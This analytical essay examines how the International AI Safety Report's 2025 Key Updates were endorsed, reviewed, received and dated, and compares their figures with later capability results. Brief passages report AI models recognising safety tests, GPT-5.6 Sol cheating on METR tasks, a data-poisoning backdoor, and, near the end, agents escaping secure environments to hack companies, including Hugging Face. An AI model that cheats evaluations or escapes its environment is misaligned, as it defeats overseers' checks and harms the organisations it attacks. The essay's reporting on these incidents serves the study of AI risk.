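A person or a government can support a report by writing it, reviewing a draft, advising the people in charge or endorsing the finished text.

Writers are responsible for individual sentences but need not agree with all of them. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025) states in its disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any particular writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues softened this to "does not necessarily represent".

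Reviewers read a draft and point out mistakes or gaps. The writers can ignore their comments, so a company that reviewed a draft may disagree with much of the published version. The Senior Advisers and the Expert Advisory Panel have a standing role and can influence the scope as well as the details, but Bengio can overrule either group.

Endorsing a report means accepting the finished text as one's own position. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed this kind of approval for the UN panel's final report. An Advisory Council would approve the report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The council could also change the wording if two-thirds of its members supported each amendment. The aim was "political buy-in", presumably because people who have voted for a text find it harder to dismiss.

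Countries nominate advisers to give technical feedback on the International AI Safety Report, but they do not vote on it. In July 2025 the UK government listed advisers including Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Mona Nemer, Canada's Chief Science Advisor; and Hiroaki Kitano, a Sony executive nominated by Japan. Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone. Comments from Zeng or Kitano do not commit the Chinese or Japanese government to anything.

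One duty on that list goes beyond advice. Panel members "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries, which is hard to do if they reject those findings, but this duty binds the nominee and not the government.

The United States had a nominee in July 2025, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, but it is not among the 29 countries that Bengio and colleagues count for the 2026 edition. Bengio said at the time that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Yet the Report's published procedures do not mention signing, and a nominee who gives only technical feedback should have nothing to sign. The US government apparently saw being listed as some kind of approval, despite the disclaimers.

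Bengio's office opened its February 2026 press release on PR Newswire with the more accurate wording, in which a panel of nominees backs the Report. It kept the phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations". That is true of the 2026 edition, which had 29 countries and three organisations, but a quick reader will take it to mean more than 30 countries.

The same phrase appears in a March 2026 copy of the First Key Update's web version, stored on Longterm Wiki's *International AI Safety Report (October 2025)* page. The October PDF instead refers to 30 countries plus the UN, the EU and the OECD. The Secretariat may have edited the web page after the US dropped out, but the October press release already used the looser phrase, so the two versions may have differed from the start.

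### The procedures of 2024

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the only known public rules for the Report. The government published it in February, before the first publication in the series.

The procedures give the Chair the final say on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. The Panel should meet at least twice while each report is being developed, with the Chair presiding, to comment on drafts. The Secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. If Panel members disagree, the Chair and the Secretariat look for a consensus, and if they find none, the Chair decides. Members also see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

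The option to dissent is the main check on the Chair's power. A Panel member who loses an argument cannot block the text but can record the disagreement in a note, which could tell an official in another country that one nominee thought a risk was overstated. Neither Key Update contains such a note, perhaps because nobody disagreed strongly enough or because nobody offered members the option.

The option may not have applied to the updates. The UK government limited the rules on the Chair, the Panel and dissent to the "first two iterations of the first report", which turned out to be the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The general principles come before the sentence setting this limit, so it may not cover them. They call for an open process, high-quality sources, a breadth of expert views and neutrality on policy. Officials also wrote that the whole document should be reviewed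 and updated before any further reports.

No revised version of the 2024 procedures document has turned up. The change log on the UK government's notice has two entries, one for the original publication and one for a new list of Panel members in July 2025. The notice still presents the 2024 document as the description of how the Report works, including the option to dissent. The simplest guess is that the team carried on with the old procedures. However, the UK government has since moved the Report to a separate website, and a newer version could be there or in an internal document. The government confirmed that the January 2025 edition followed the agreed procedures, but neither Key Update includes a similar statement.

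The 2024 document has no rule on updates either, so it is unclear whether an update counts as a "Report". If it does, the Panel should have met at least six times for the two Key Updates and the 2026 edition, which all came out within 111 days. If the updates belong to the 2026 edition's cycle, two meetings could have covered all three. The contributor pages fit a shared cycle better, because both updates refer readers to the 2026 edition's Panel membership.

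The procedures also don't mention review by companies, civil society organisations or independent specialists, who take part in the full editions by custom. If the team published the Key Updates without their review, it broke no written procedure, but it would have found it harder to meet the principle about a breadth of views.

Another principle is transparency about contributors' interests. The contributor pages meet it only partly, because they list affiliations but no other interests. The First Key Update gives no affiliation for its two lead writers. The Second lists Clare as independent and Prunkl at Inria, a French research institute.

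### The contributors, counted

The table counts the people and organisations listed on the contributor and acknowledgement pages of the three publications. Page counts are for the PDFs and include references.

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead writers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other writers | 16 | 11 | 31 |
| Senior Advisers | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Countries with a seat on the Panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
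| Outside individuals thanked for comments | 5 | 3 | 71 |
| Civil society organisations | none named | none named | 30 |
| Companies | none named | none named | 18 |
| Secretariat staff | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Pages | 32 | 28 | 220 |

The 31 other writers of the 2026 edition are three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Both updates list Privitera and Mindermann in the writing group, but the edition lists them as advisers to the Chair, so they are not in the table's last column.

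Nine members of the writing group worked on both updates. Seven are the chapter leads and core writers of the 2026 edition, and the other two are Privitera and Mindermann. Everyone who wrote for either update also has a role in the edition, but 15 of the edition's 33 writers worked on neither update. Both updates have the same Senior Advisers, and the edition adds only Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University.

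The writing group probably shrank between October and November because the subject changed. Sam Manning, for example, co-wrote a study of AI in legal work that Bengio and colleagues cite in the October section on jobs. He is not among the writers of the November update, which does not cover jobs. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley joined for the November update.

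The updates had plenty of writers for their length. The First Key Update has about 1.8 pages per writer and the Second about 2.2, compared with 6.7 in the 2026 edition. This is a crude measure, since some people may have contributed a paragraph and others a chapter.

The updates' shorter length explains only part of the gap in outside review between them and the 2026 edition. At that edition's rate per page, the First Key Update would have named about ten individual commenters instead of five, and the Second about nine instead of three. They would also have named about seven and six organisations, respectively.

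October's press release and PR Newswire's November release both describe the Report as "authored by" more than 100 independent experts, but most of them advised or reviewed and did not write. That figure also covers the Report as a whole. The First Key Update names 47 people, including the Chair and the five commenters but excluding the Secretariat and production staff. Adding all 33 seats on the Panel brings the total to 80.

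### Which stages of review the updates document

Bengio and colleagues describe a staged review of the 2026 edition. Outside specialists first read early drafts. The writers then combined the chapters into a single draft, which went to the Panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Finally, the writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair adopted the comments they thought appropriate.

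Neither Key Update describes a process of this kind, so the contributor pages are the only evidence. Bengio and colleagues thank the named specialists for "support, comments and feedback", which could mean a close reading of the whole draft or an email about one paragraph. They list the Senior Advisers by name but do not say what the advisers did.

Both updates include the sentence "The Expert Advisory Panel provided technical feedback only", which makes clear that the Panel did not approve the text. But the same sentence appears in the 2026 edition, as part of a standard paragraph about the Panel's role in "the Report", so it does not establish that Panel members read a draft of either update, though someone probably sent them one.

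There is no record of comments from companies or civil society on either update, but some may have commented without disclosing it. AI Forum New Zealand, for example, handled its response to the January 2025 edition of the Report through a small sub-committee because the process was confidential. It says 80 organisations were invited to contribute to that edition.

The 2026 acknowledgements may also cover work on the updates. All eight commenters named in the updates reappear among the edition's 71 informal reviewers. They may have read drafts of both, or the Secretariat may have thanked them again for the same help. The same could be true of some of the 48 organisations.

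If companies and civil society groups did not see the updates, the specialists could not fully replace them. Marius Hobbhahn, who commented on the First Key Update, co-wrote three studies cited in its section on monitoring and control, one of them with Bengio. Someone in that position will notice if the writers have misread an experiment. It is harder for him to judge whether monitoring and control deserves a section when manipulation does not get one, and a civil society group with other priorities is more likely to raise that question.

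Writers and reviewers are not fully separate in the 2026 edition either. Five of the 30 civil society reviewers are organisations that also had someone on the writing team: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI.

Of the 12 companies whose safety frameworks the Second Key Update discusses, eight are among the edition's industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A company can correct factual mistakes about its framework, but it also has reason to want a more favorable description. If these companies did not see the November draft, they had no chance to correct mistakes in it or press for kinder wording.

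### Australia's four extra contributors

The Australian government's page on the First Key Update lists four "civil society and industry contributors": the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors Policy. Its page on the Second Key Update lists the same four. Neither update names any of them.

An official most likely copied the list from elsewhere. The Australian government's page for the 2026 edition also credits the four, correctly, since Bengio and colleagues name them all as reviewers of that edition. The government's list for the January 2025 edition is different. It credits a temporary expert group and leaves out Good Ancestors Policy.

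All four pages date from the same revision on 1 June 2026, when the officials could use the 2026 edition's acknowledgements. The page for that edition also has a publication date of 3 February 2025, a year too early, so whoever prepared the pages did not check every detail.

The *2025 Impact Report* of the Gradient Institute, a Sydney non-profit and one of the four organisations, describes reviewing specific technical components and several full drafts of the February 2026 edition. It does not mention the Key Updates, although both updates came out in the year it covers. Because impact reports list achievements, the omission is some evidence that the institute did little or no work on the updates, but its staff may have seen them as part of the same job.

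The four organisations may have contributed to the updates without reviewing them. The same people were writing the updates and the edition in the autumn of 2025, so an Australian comment on a draft chapter of the edition could have led to a change in an update on the same subject. The Australian pages are therefore weak evidence for a wider review of the updates.

### Did the updates keep the Report's standards?

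In Transformer, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl claim that the Key Updates keep the Report's "high standards", but they do not explain why a shorter and faster publication would do so. Their claim is supported mainly by the people involved, the narrower scope and the rules on sources.

The Chair, the lead writers, the core of the writing team and all but one of the Senior Advisers worked on both the Key Updates and the 2026 edition. The list of names is evidence of who was available, but not of how carefully they read the updates, and they were preparing that much longer edition at the same time.

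On the other hand, an update takes little time to check. The Second Key Update is 14 pages long from foreword to conclusion, with four diagrams and charts. A Senior Adviser could read it closely in an evening, which nobody could do with the full edition. So the overlap in people is decent evidence that the updates are accurate, provided the advisers saw the drafts.

The narrower scope should also help, because a report on fewer subjects needs fewer experts. But readers cannot see which subjects the writers considered and dropped. A short text also has less room for caveats, such as the 50% success rate that is missing from the First Key Update's introduction.

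The extra review of the 2026 edition had mixed results. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues misdescribe the 77% result from the DARPA competition, which they had reported correctly in the First Key Update with far fewer named reviewers. Their list of key developments also omits the 80% success rate at which the half-hour task length was measured. More than 100 reviewers and advisers either missed these problems or failed to get them changed.

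The easiest mistakes to find in the First Key Update are smaller. One sentence about attackers and defenders in the summary of risks is garbled. Another refers readers to the Introduction for a discussion of companies' precautions that is actually at the start of the chapter on risks. These slips suggest haste, but they don't mislead anyone about AI. A handful of errors does not show that wider review makes no difference, since the 2026 edition might have contained many more without it.

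The rules on sources also look the same. In the First Key Update, 44 of the 168 references have an asterisk, which marks a document published by an AI company or a preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. A few company posts lack the mark. The 2024 principles allow sources without peer review throughout the series, so this dependence on company sources is a weakness of the Report in general, not just the updates.

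Those principles also call for presenting disagreements fairly, which is harder in a short document. Bengio and colleagues made a reasonable effort. In the October update, they devote a paragraph to whether reasoning models really reason, citing one study in which the models failed on problems above a certain complexity and another in which scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. They also say that researchers still disagree about whether current AI would substantially help a realistic attacker build a biological weapon. In the November update, they acknowledge significant disagreement about whether current safeguards are appropriate or sufficient.

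The February 2026 edition covers the same months and had a wider review, but that review came too late to help officials who used the October update that autumn. Bengio and colleagues also did not publish a list of what they had changed from the update. Several of the update's figures are missing from the edition's chapter on capabilities, and readers cannot tell whether a reviewer objected to them or the writers found better examples.

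Whether lighter review lowers an update's authority depends on why people defer to the Report. Someone who wants an accurate summary of recent studies loses little by using a Key Update, because its authors were well qualified, its text was short enough to check, and its known errors are no worse than the annual edition's.

The Report also draws authority from having given people from many countries, and from outside the field's inner circle, a chance to object before publication. An official in Nairobi or Jakarta may accept a judgement about AI companies partly for that reason. The updates offer less evidence of such review. Their contributor pages document no civil society or industry review and give little detail about what the Panel did. Other scientific panels also have to trade this kind of legitimacy against speed, and a faster product can reasonably have a smaller review. The problem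 is that the update claimed the same expert input and backing as the full edition without telling readers who had seen the draft.

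## How the updates were received

Neither Key Update seems to have drawn much reaction outside the project. No independent news report on either one has turned up, and the only known citation in a parliamentary document is part of a footnote. The 2026 edition of the report received more press coverage.

Reception can mean notice, use or criticism, and each needs its own evidence. Officials can ignore an update that was announced online or rely on one that no newspaper has mentioned. The table lists the public evidence known in early December 2026. The counts are minimums, and the last two rows cover only the United Kingdom.

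| Trace | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release from the Chair's office | yes | yes | yes |
| Notices from governments or institutes with a link to the Panel | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent news reports | none known | none known | 3 |
| Summaries by law firms or civil society | none known | none known | 2 |
| Parliamentary briefings that cite it | 1 | none known | none known |
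| Parliamentary debates that mention it | none known | none known | 1 |

### Coverage and republication

Bengio's office announced both updates through the press release service PR Newswire. The news agencies AAP in Australia and Kyodo in Japan carried the releases on their websites under the original headlines. The text on these pages is the Chair's own, although in search results they look like coverage by two national agencies. News outlets also republished the February press release for the 2026 edition. Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026), for example, reproduces it almost word for word.

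The institutions that wrote their own notices of the updates had a connection to the Report. DFKI, a German research centre, reported in *Second key update to the AI Safety Report* that attackers could still get around protective measures and that the effectiveness of many precautions was poorly researched. It had published a similar notice in October. Its chief executive, Antonio Krüger, represents Germany on the Panel and is supposed to promote the findings there, so the notices show that he did this but don't show that the updates reached anyone new.

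The Australian government's page on the First Key Update gives 15 October 2025 as its publication date, but it refers to the November update in the past tense. Officials must have written at least part of it later, so the page is poor evidence that the government noticed the update in October. Officials still thought both updates worth presenting in June 2026, four months after the newer edition of the report came out.

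The Australian government also concluded that the First Key Update points to the need for more work on governing the use of AI, a conclusion that Bengio and his co-writers had avoided. Its page for the Second Key Update says that 12 companies published safety frameworks in 2025. By the update's own figures, up to five of the 12 could already have had one, so the statement is right only if it counts revised frameworks as well as new ones.

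The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, lists the Second Key Update in its online repository as a preprint by Bengio and colleagues. The listing is probably routine record-keeping, because the institute had someone on the Report's writing team.

Reporters covered the 2026 edition. *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from the German technology news site heise, is a full article on the edition's findings, including the 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week and the weakness of existing safeguards, but it does not mention the Key Updates. Like the Australian officials, heise's reporter presented findings as advice, writing that the Report "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure. *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*, from the Canadian technology site BetaKit, discusses the edition alongside a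 new PwC Canada survey, in which 36% of organisations still had no dedicated function for governing AI.

Two specialist summaries also covered the edition. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on a law firm's blog, goes through the edition's three central questions. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, from a civil society project, notes that few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law. No specialist summary of the Second Key Update is known, though it was all about risk management and might have been expected to attract one.

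A search can miss articles, so it helps to compare how one outlet treated different publications. In October, Transformer ran an opinion article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl about their own update. In February, it assigned its own journalist, who interviewed Bengio before the launch. The interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), quotes the opinion article and has one short passage on the October publication, which it calls an "interim update". It does not mention the November update, even though Bengio spent part of the interview arguing that efforts to reduce risk were falling behind.

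There was a similar but smaller difference at DFKI, which labelled its *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) a press release but did not give its November notice that label.

### Citations and parliamentary use

The only known official citation of the updates is in a briefing by the House of Lords Library, which prepares background material for members of the UK's upper house. The briefing, written for a debate on 8 January 2026, covers whether people could lose control of advanced AI. It cites page 20 of the First Key Update to support its statement that experts agree AI systems cannot currently undermine human control. The same footnote also cites the January 2025 edition. The briefing wrongly dates the update to 5 October, ten days before it was published.

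Of the briefing's 44 footnotes, ten cite the January 2025 edition, which was almost a year old by then, and one cites the update. The Library took its account of how people might lose control almost entirely from the older edition. For more recent evidence, the main text quotes the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 18 December 2025 rather than the update. That report found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving.

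More than half the briefing deals with ways to reduce the risk, yet it never cites the Second Key Update. The Library relied instead on government documents and on organisations such as RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had recommended specific measures. The update made no recommendations, so it was less useful for this part of the briefing.

None of the first eight speakers in the debate mentioned the Report or its updates, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the parliamentary record. They quoted AI company executives, open letters by scientists and a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened the debate, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech.

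The House of Commons held a 90-minute debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, fifteen days after the Second Key Update. Nobody named either update or the Report (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but two MPs mentioned Bengio, who chairs the assessments. Iqbal Mohamed, who had secured the debate, quoted his remark that people would be "basically cooked" if they built unaligned AI smarter than themselves. Ben Lake cited his support for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

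In questions that day, Anneliese Dodds doubted that AI companies were keeping to international agreements, and Victoria Collins asked what the government was doing about labels and watermarks for AI-generated content. The November update had evidence on both topics, covering companies' mixed record on earlier voluntary commitments and techniques for marking content. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, instead pointed to the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models and did not answer the question about watermarks.

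The 2026 edition, unlike the updates, was named in a House of Lords debate. On the day of its release, Lord Tarassenko described it there as an assessment by 100 experts and, citing its findings on the speed of AI progress, asked the government to set up an expert commission on superintelligent AI. The government's spokesperson, Lord Leong, replied by describing the AI Security Institute's tests and did not address the Report or the proposed commission (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

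The first full edition reached Parliament more directly. On 29 January 2025, the day it was published, Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle (2025) presented the report as part of the government's work on AI safety and public trust. No similar letter is known for either update, and Onwurah did not mention either one when she spoke in the December debate.

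No reliable citation count is available for either update, so it is unclear how much researchers use them. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because anyone writing after February 2026 could cite the new edition of the report for many of the same findings.

### Criticism

Few people have published comments on the updates. The mathematician Arthur Charpentier discussed their format in an essay on his blog, Freakonometrics. No outside expert is known to have published a detailed challenge to either update's findings.

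A reader commenting on the Transformer article by Bengio and colleagues borrowed a point from the business scholar Ethan Mollick to argue that AI would bring large gains even if developers stopped improving their models, because most people do not yet know what existing systems can do and large companies are slow to adopt them. The reader guessed that OpenAI would be at GPT-7 by the time an average business had worked out how to use GPT-5.

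The comment, which received no replies, does not dispute anything in the update, and Bengio and his co-writers had made a similar point about slow adoption. But it puts more emphasis on adoption. If adoption is the bottleneck, new test scores matter less to a policymaker than evidence about what businesses and public services are doing with older models, and the First Key Update had much less of that evidence.

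The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the updates were sound, because they had few known readers, who mostly summarised them or cited them in passing. The Australian sentence about 12 companies suggests that even institutions that promoted the updates did not always check the details.

### Why the reaction was small

Bengio and his co-writers wrote the updates for policymakers, so they may not have minded the lack of newspaper articles. But reporters did cover the 2026 edition, which has the same intended readers, and some of what they reported had already appeared in the First Key Update in October. heise reported that AI had advanced most in mathematics, programming, science and autonomous operation, and the update had described progress in all four. Transformer's interview mentions that models increasingly recognise safety tests, a finding that was also in the update, though based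 on less evidence.

The summit in India gave the edition a better occasion for coverage, and PR Newswire carried a release that tied its findings to the discussions there. A complete assessment is also easier to present as an event than a supplement to a volume from the previous January. These advantages probably explain most of the difference in press coverage, but they explain much less about why members of Parliament ignored the updates in two debates on AI safety, since neither debate depended on a summit.

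The approach of the next edition better explains the limited attention to the Second Key Update than to the First. The First had about six weeks longer before the new edition replaced it, and the Second seems to have received less attention. A journalist who heard in November that a full edition was coming early in the new year had good reason to wait. But the two updates also differ in subject, and safeguards may interest fewer people than new capabilities do. Two cases are too few to separate these effects. The approach of the 2026 edition can hardly explain the silence of speakers in the December debate, since they could not yet have cited it.

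Competition from the AI Security Institute probably affected how the updates were received in Britain. The institute's trends report gave lawmakers results from a government body's own tests. For example, the share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that models could complete rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Ministers also have an obvious reason to cite an institute that the government funds. The trends report cannot explain anything that happened before it appeared on 18 December, but ministers were already citing the institute's tests by then.

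The updates may also have reached governments privately. Each of the 30 countries with a seat on the Panel could pass an update directly to the officials who needed it, and an internal email or briefing would normally leave no public record. The UK had an even more direct route because staff at the AI Security Institute help run the Secretariat. If the updates worked this way, their influence would probably not appear in press coverage or parliamentary debates.

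This possibility is hard to test and deserves little weight without evidence. If officials in many countries had relied on the updates for months, some would probably have cited one in a public strategy, consultation or answer to a legislature. But the known records come mostly from Britain, where officials could ask their own institute. Governments without one had more to gain from a free 32-page summary, and their documents are less likely to be in English or easy to search. The updates could therefore have been more useful in those countries than the British record suggests, but no public example is known.

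## How old the Report's evidence was at each date

In the November 2025 press release on PR Newswire, Bengio said the aim was to "continually provide decision-makers around the world with timely updates". The updates' timeliness can mostly be calculated from dates, though officials' use of them is hard to establish.

Publication lag is the time from a publication's evidence cut-off to its release, which is the age of its newest evidence on the day it comes out. Age at replacement is the age of that same evidence when the next publication on the same subject comes out.

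### Lag and age for each publication

For three of the five publications, only the earliest possible cut-off date is known, so the table gives the maximum age of their evidence. The First Key Update cites a preprint from September 2025, and the Second cites one from about the start of November. The table uses the first day of each of those months as the cut-off.

| Evidence | Cut-off | Publication lag | Next publication on the subject | Age at replacement |
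|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | March 2024 or later | up to 77 days | First full edition | up to 334 days |
| First full edition, capabilities and selected risks | 5 December 2024 | 55 days | First Key Update | 314 days |
| First full edition, safeguards and risk management | 5 December 2024 | 55 days | Second Key Update | 355 days |
| First Key Update | September 2025 or later | up to 44 days | Second full edition | up to 155 days |
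| Second Key Update | November 2025 or later | up to 24 days | Second full edition | up to 94 days |
| Second full edition | 30 November 2025 | 65 days | none known | 370 days by 5 December 2026 |

Without the updates, the evidence in the January 2025 edition would have been 425 days (about 14 months) old when the 2026 edition came out. The First Key Update cut this to just over 10 months for capabilities and the risks it covered, and the Second cut it to a little under 12 months for safeguards and risk management. On subjects that neither update covered in any depth, such as manipulation, the evidence was still about 14 months old.

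Publication lag accounts for only 55 of those 425 days, so publishing more often would have helped more than editing faster. Even if Bengio's team had published the first edition on the day they finished writing it, its evidence would have been more than a year old when the second appeared.

Some of the evidence may be much older than the cut-off date. The Second Key Update charts how often attackers got past safeguards, and the newest models in that chart date from July 2025, four months before the update's release.

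The 2026 edition's figures on task length have the same problem. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR found GPT-5 could complete tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes half the time and tasks of 25 minutes 80% of the time. The edition gives matching figures, so it probably relies on the same measurement of a model from August 2025. That measurement was about six months old when the edition came out, although the edition's cut-off was only two months before publication.

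The Key Updates could also include new evidence quickly. In October 2025, researchers reported that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it behave in undesired ways when a user typed certain prompts. Bengio and colleagues included the result in the Second Key Update within eight weeks. Someone who read only the full editions would have waited at least another 70 days for it.

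### The same two updates, evenly spaced

If the two updates had been evenly spaced between the full editions, they would have appeared around 1 June and 2 October 2025. The next table compares that schedule with the real one. "Oldest" is the greatest age that the Report's newest evidence on a subject reached between the two full editions, and "average" is its mean age over those 370 days. The calculation uses each update's maximum lag from the first table, except in the last row, where it uses 44 days for both updates.

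| Schedule | Capabilities, oldest | Capabilities, average | Safeguards, oldest | Safeguards, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 425 days | 240 days | 425 days | 240 days |
| Actual dates | 314 days | 159 days | 355 days | 177 days |
| Even spacing, one subject each | 291 days | 151 days | 301 days | 147 days |
| Even spacing, both subjects in each | 178 days | 109 days | 178 days | 109 days |

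Spacing the publications evenly would, by itself, have done little to keep the evidence on capabilities current. An update in June would have replaced the old evidence much sooner, but nothing newer would have appeared until February. It would also have missed the Olympiad results of July 2025 and the release of GPT-5 in August, two of the main advances in the actual update.

Each subject got only one update, which was a larger weakness than the late dates. Covering both subjects in both updates would have kept the evidence under six months old all year. But the writers would have had to review twice as many subjects for each update, or write half as much about each, and they were also preparing the 2026 edition for part of that time.

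### How much AI changes in ten months

The length of software task that AI systems can complete gives a rough idea of what these delays mean. By the figures that Bengio and colleagues gave in Transformer, it roughly tripled in the seven months to August 2025, from 40 minutes to just over two hours. If the end point is exactly two hours, the doubling time is:

7 months ÷ log₂(120 ÷ 40) ≈ 4.4 months

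At that pace, task length grows about fivefold in the 314 days before the First Key Update and about ninefold in the 425 days between the first edition's cut-off and the second edition's release. Without the update, an official relying on the first edition in early February 2026 would have pictured systems that could handle tasks about a ninth as long as the best systems could at the time.

This calculation assumes exponential growth at the same pace outside those seven months. It also depends heavily on the end points. With GPT-5's more exact figure of 2 hours 17 minutes, the doubling time falls to 3.9 months and the growth over 425 days rises to almost twelvefold.

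Those figures are for a 50% success rate. Growth may be slower at the stricter 80% threshold, where the 2026 edition also reports at least a tripling, but over 12 months instead of seven.

The estimate applies to software and related research tasks. The First Key Update cites preliminary evidence that AI improved at similar rates in operating a computer by sight and in self-driving, though it performed worse in those fields and the evidence was weaker.

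METR's own estimates use many more models. METR (2026) revised its set of test tasks in January, and the revision alone changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

| Basis | Doubling time | Growth in 314 days | Growth in 425 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer article, January to August 2025 | 134 days | 5.0 times | 8.9 times |
| METR, since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 5.3 times | 9.5 times |
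| METR, since 2023, earlier tasks | 165 days | 3.7 times | 5.9 times |
| METR, whole period, revised tasks | 196 days | 3.0 times | 4.5 times |

The revised estimate for the period since 2023 almost exactly matches the article's 4.4 months. Even the slowest pace in the table implies that the length of the longest task AI could handle more than quadrupled between the first edition's cut-off and the second edition's release.

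The real growth was probably faster than any of these. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster cited an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is 18 times the 40 minutes of about 14 months earlier, in January 2025. The forecaster's median guess had been 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 hours as a low outcome. But the forecaster warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and people often guessed how long those would take instead of timing someone.

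By the summer, METR could no longer measure the best models well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set take a person 16 hours or more. There was also a problem with cheating. On 26 June 2026, METR reported three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks:

- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure
- about 71 hours if those attempts are left out
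- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Extending the 4.4-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for that date, so the model is close to the trend under the strictest scoring and far above it under the other two.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

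Models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the 2026 edition, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The doubling time is therefore a fair guide to how quickly evidence on coding ages, but a poor one for work whose quality can't be checked automatically.

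### The October 2025 scores and those of late 2026

Two of the October scores are now far too low. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best FrontierMath score rose from about 25% in October 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, but had predicted only 32% by the end of the year.

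The best score on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025 was 26%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, almost three times as high.

Neither pair of scores is strictly comparable. The model that scored 74.2% used tools, which can include web search and running code. Bengio and colleagues did not mention tools when they gave the 26%, so part of the rise may come from the tools instead of the model. A model that can search the web might also find discussions of the exam's questions. That is less likely for FrontierMath, whose problems are unpublished, but its two scores may come from different sets of problems or different amounts of computing power. These differences could account for several points, but hardly for a rise from 25% to 94%.

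Percentage scores also stop being informative near the top. Only 6% of the FrontierMath problems are left to distinguish the best models from better ones. A new Key Update would therefore need harder tests as well as new scores.

### Which conclusions are out of date

A conclusion can still hold after the numbers behind it are out of date. The FrontierMath score in the 2026 edition is badly out of date, but the claim it supported, that AI was improving quickly at mathematics, has become stronger. An outdated conclusion is more dangerous than an outdated score because readers are less likely to notice it.

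The edition's view of cyberattacks has held up better than its figures. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that an upcoming model had scanned the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and found 948 flaws that could give someone with limited access to a computer much greater control over it. The model also wrote patches, which a human researcher reviewed, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news. A year earlier, Bengio and colleagues had credited GPT-5 with 22 newly discovered vulnerabilities. The counts are not strictly comparable, but the scale has clearly changed.

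Whether attackers or defenders will gain more is still uncertain, as it was in the edition. OpenAI used the model for defence, but an attacker with a similar model could look for the same flaws.

The warning that tests were becoming less reliable also holds. Bengio and colleagues wrote that models had begun to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results are a clear example. METR's finding about judgement fits their description of AI capabilities as "jagged", or very uneven across tasks.

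The judgement on loss of control has aged worst. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and wrote that "current systems" lacked the capabilities for this. A few months later, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, having communicated and collaborated beforehand.

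These escapes do not refute the edition's sentence, because an incident that a company can stop and investigate falls well short of one with no clear path back to control. But the word "current" in February meant the models of late 2025, and someone who reads the sentence in December 2026 could easily apply it to systems that the writers never saw.

Bengio and colleagues partly anticipated the escapes. They noted that AI was getting better at operating autonomously, and they worried that tests might miss dangerous capabilities before a model's release. But their executive summary does not mention agents breaking out of the test environment. In that case, the harm comes before release, and a better test result would not prevent it.

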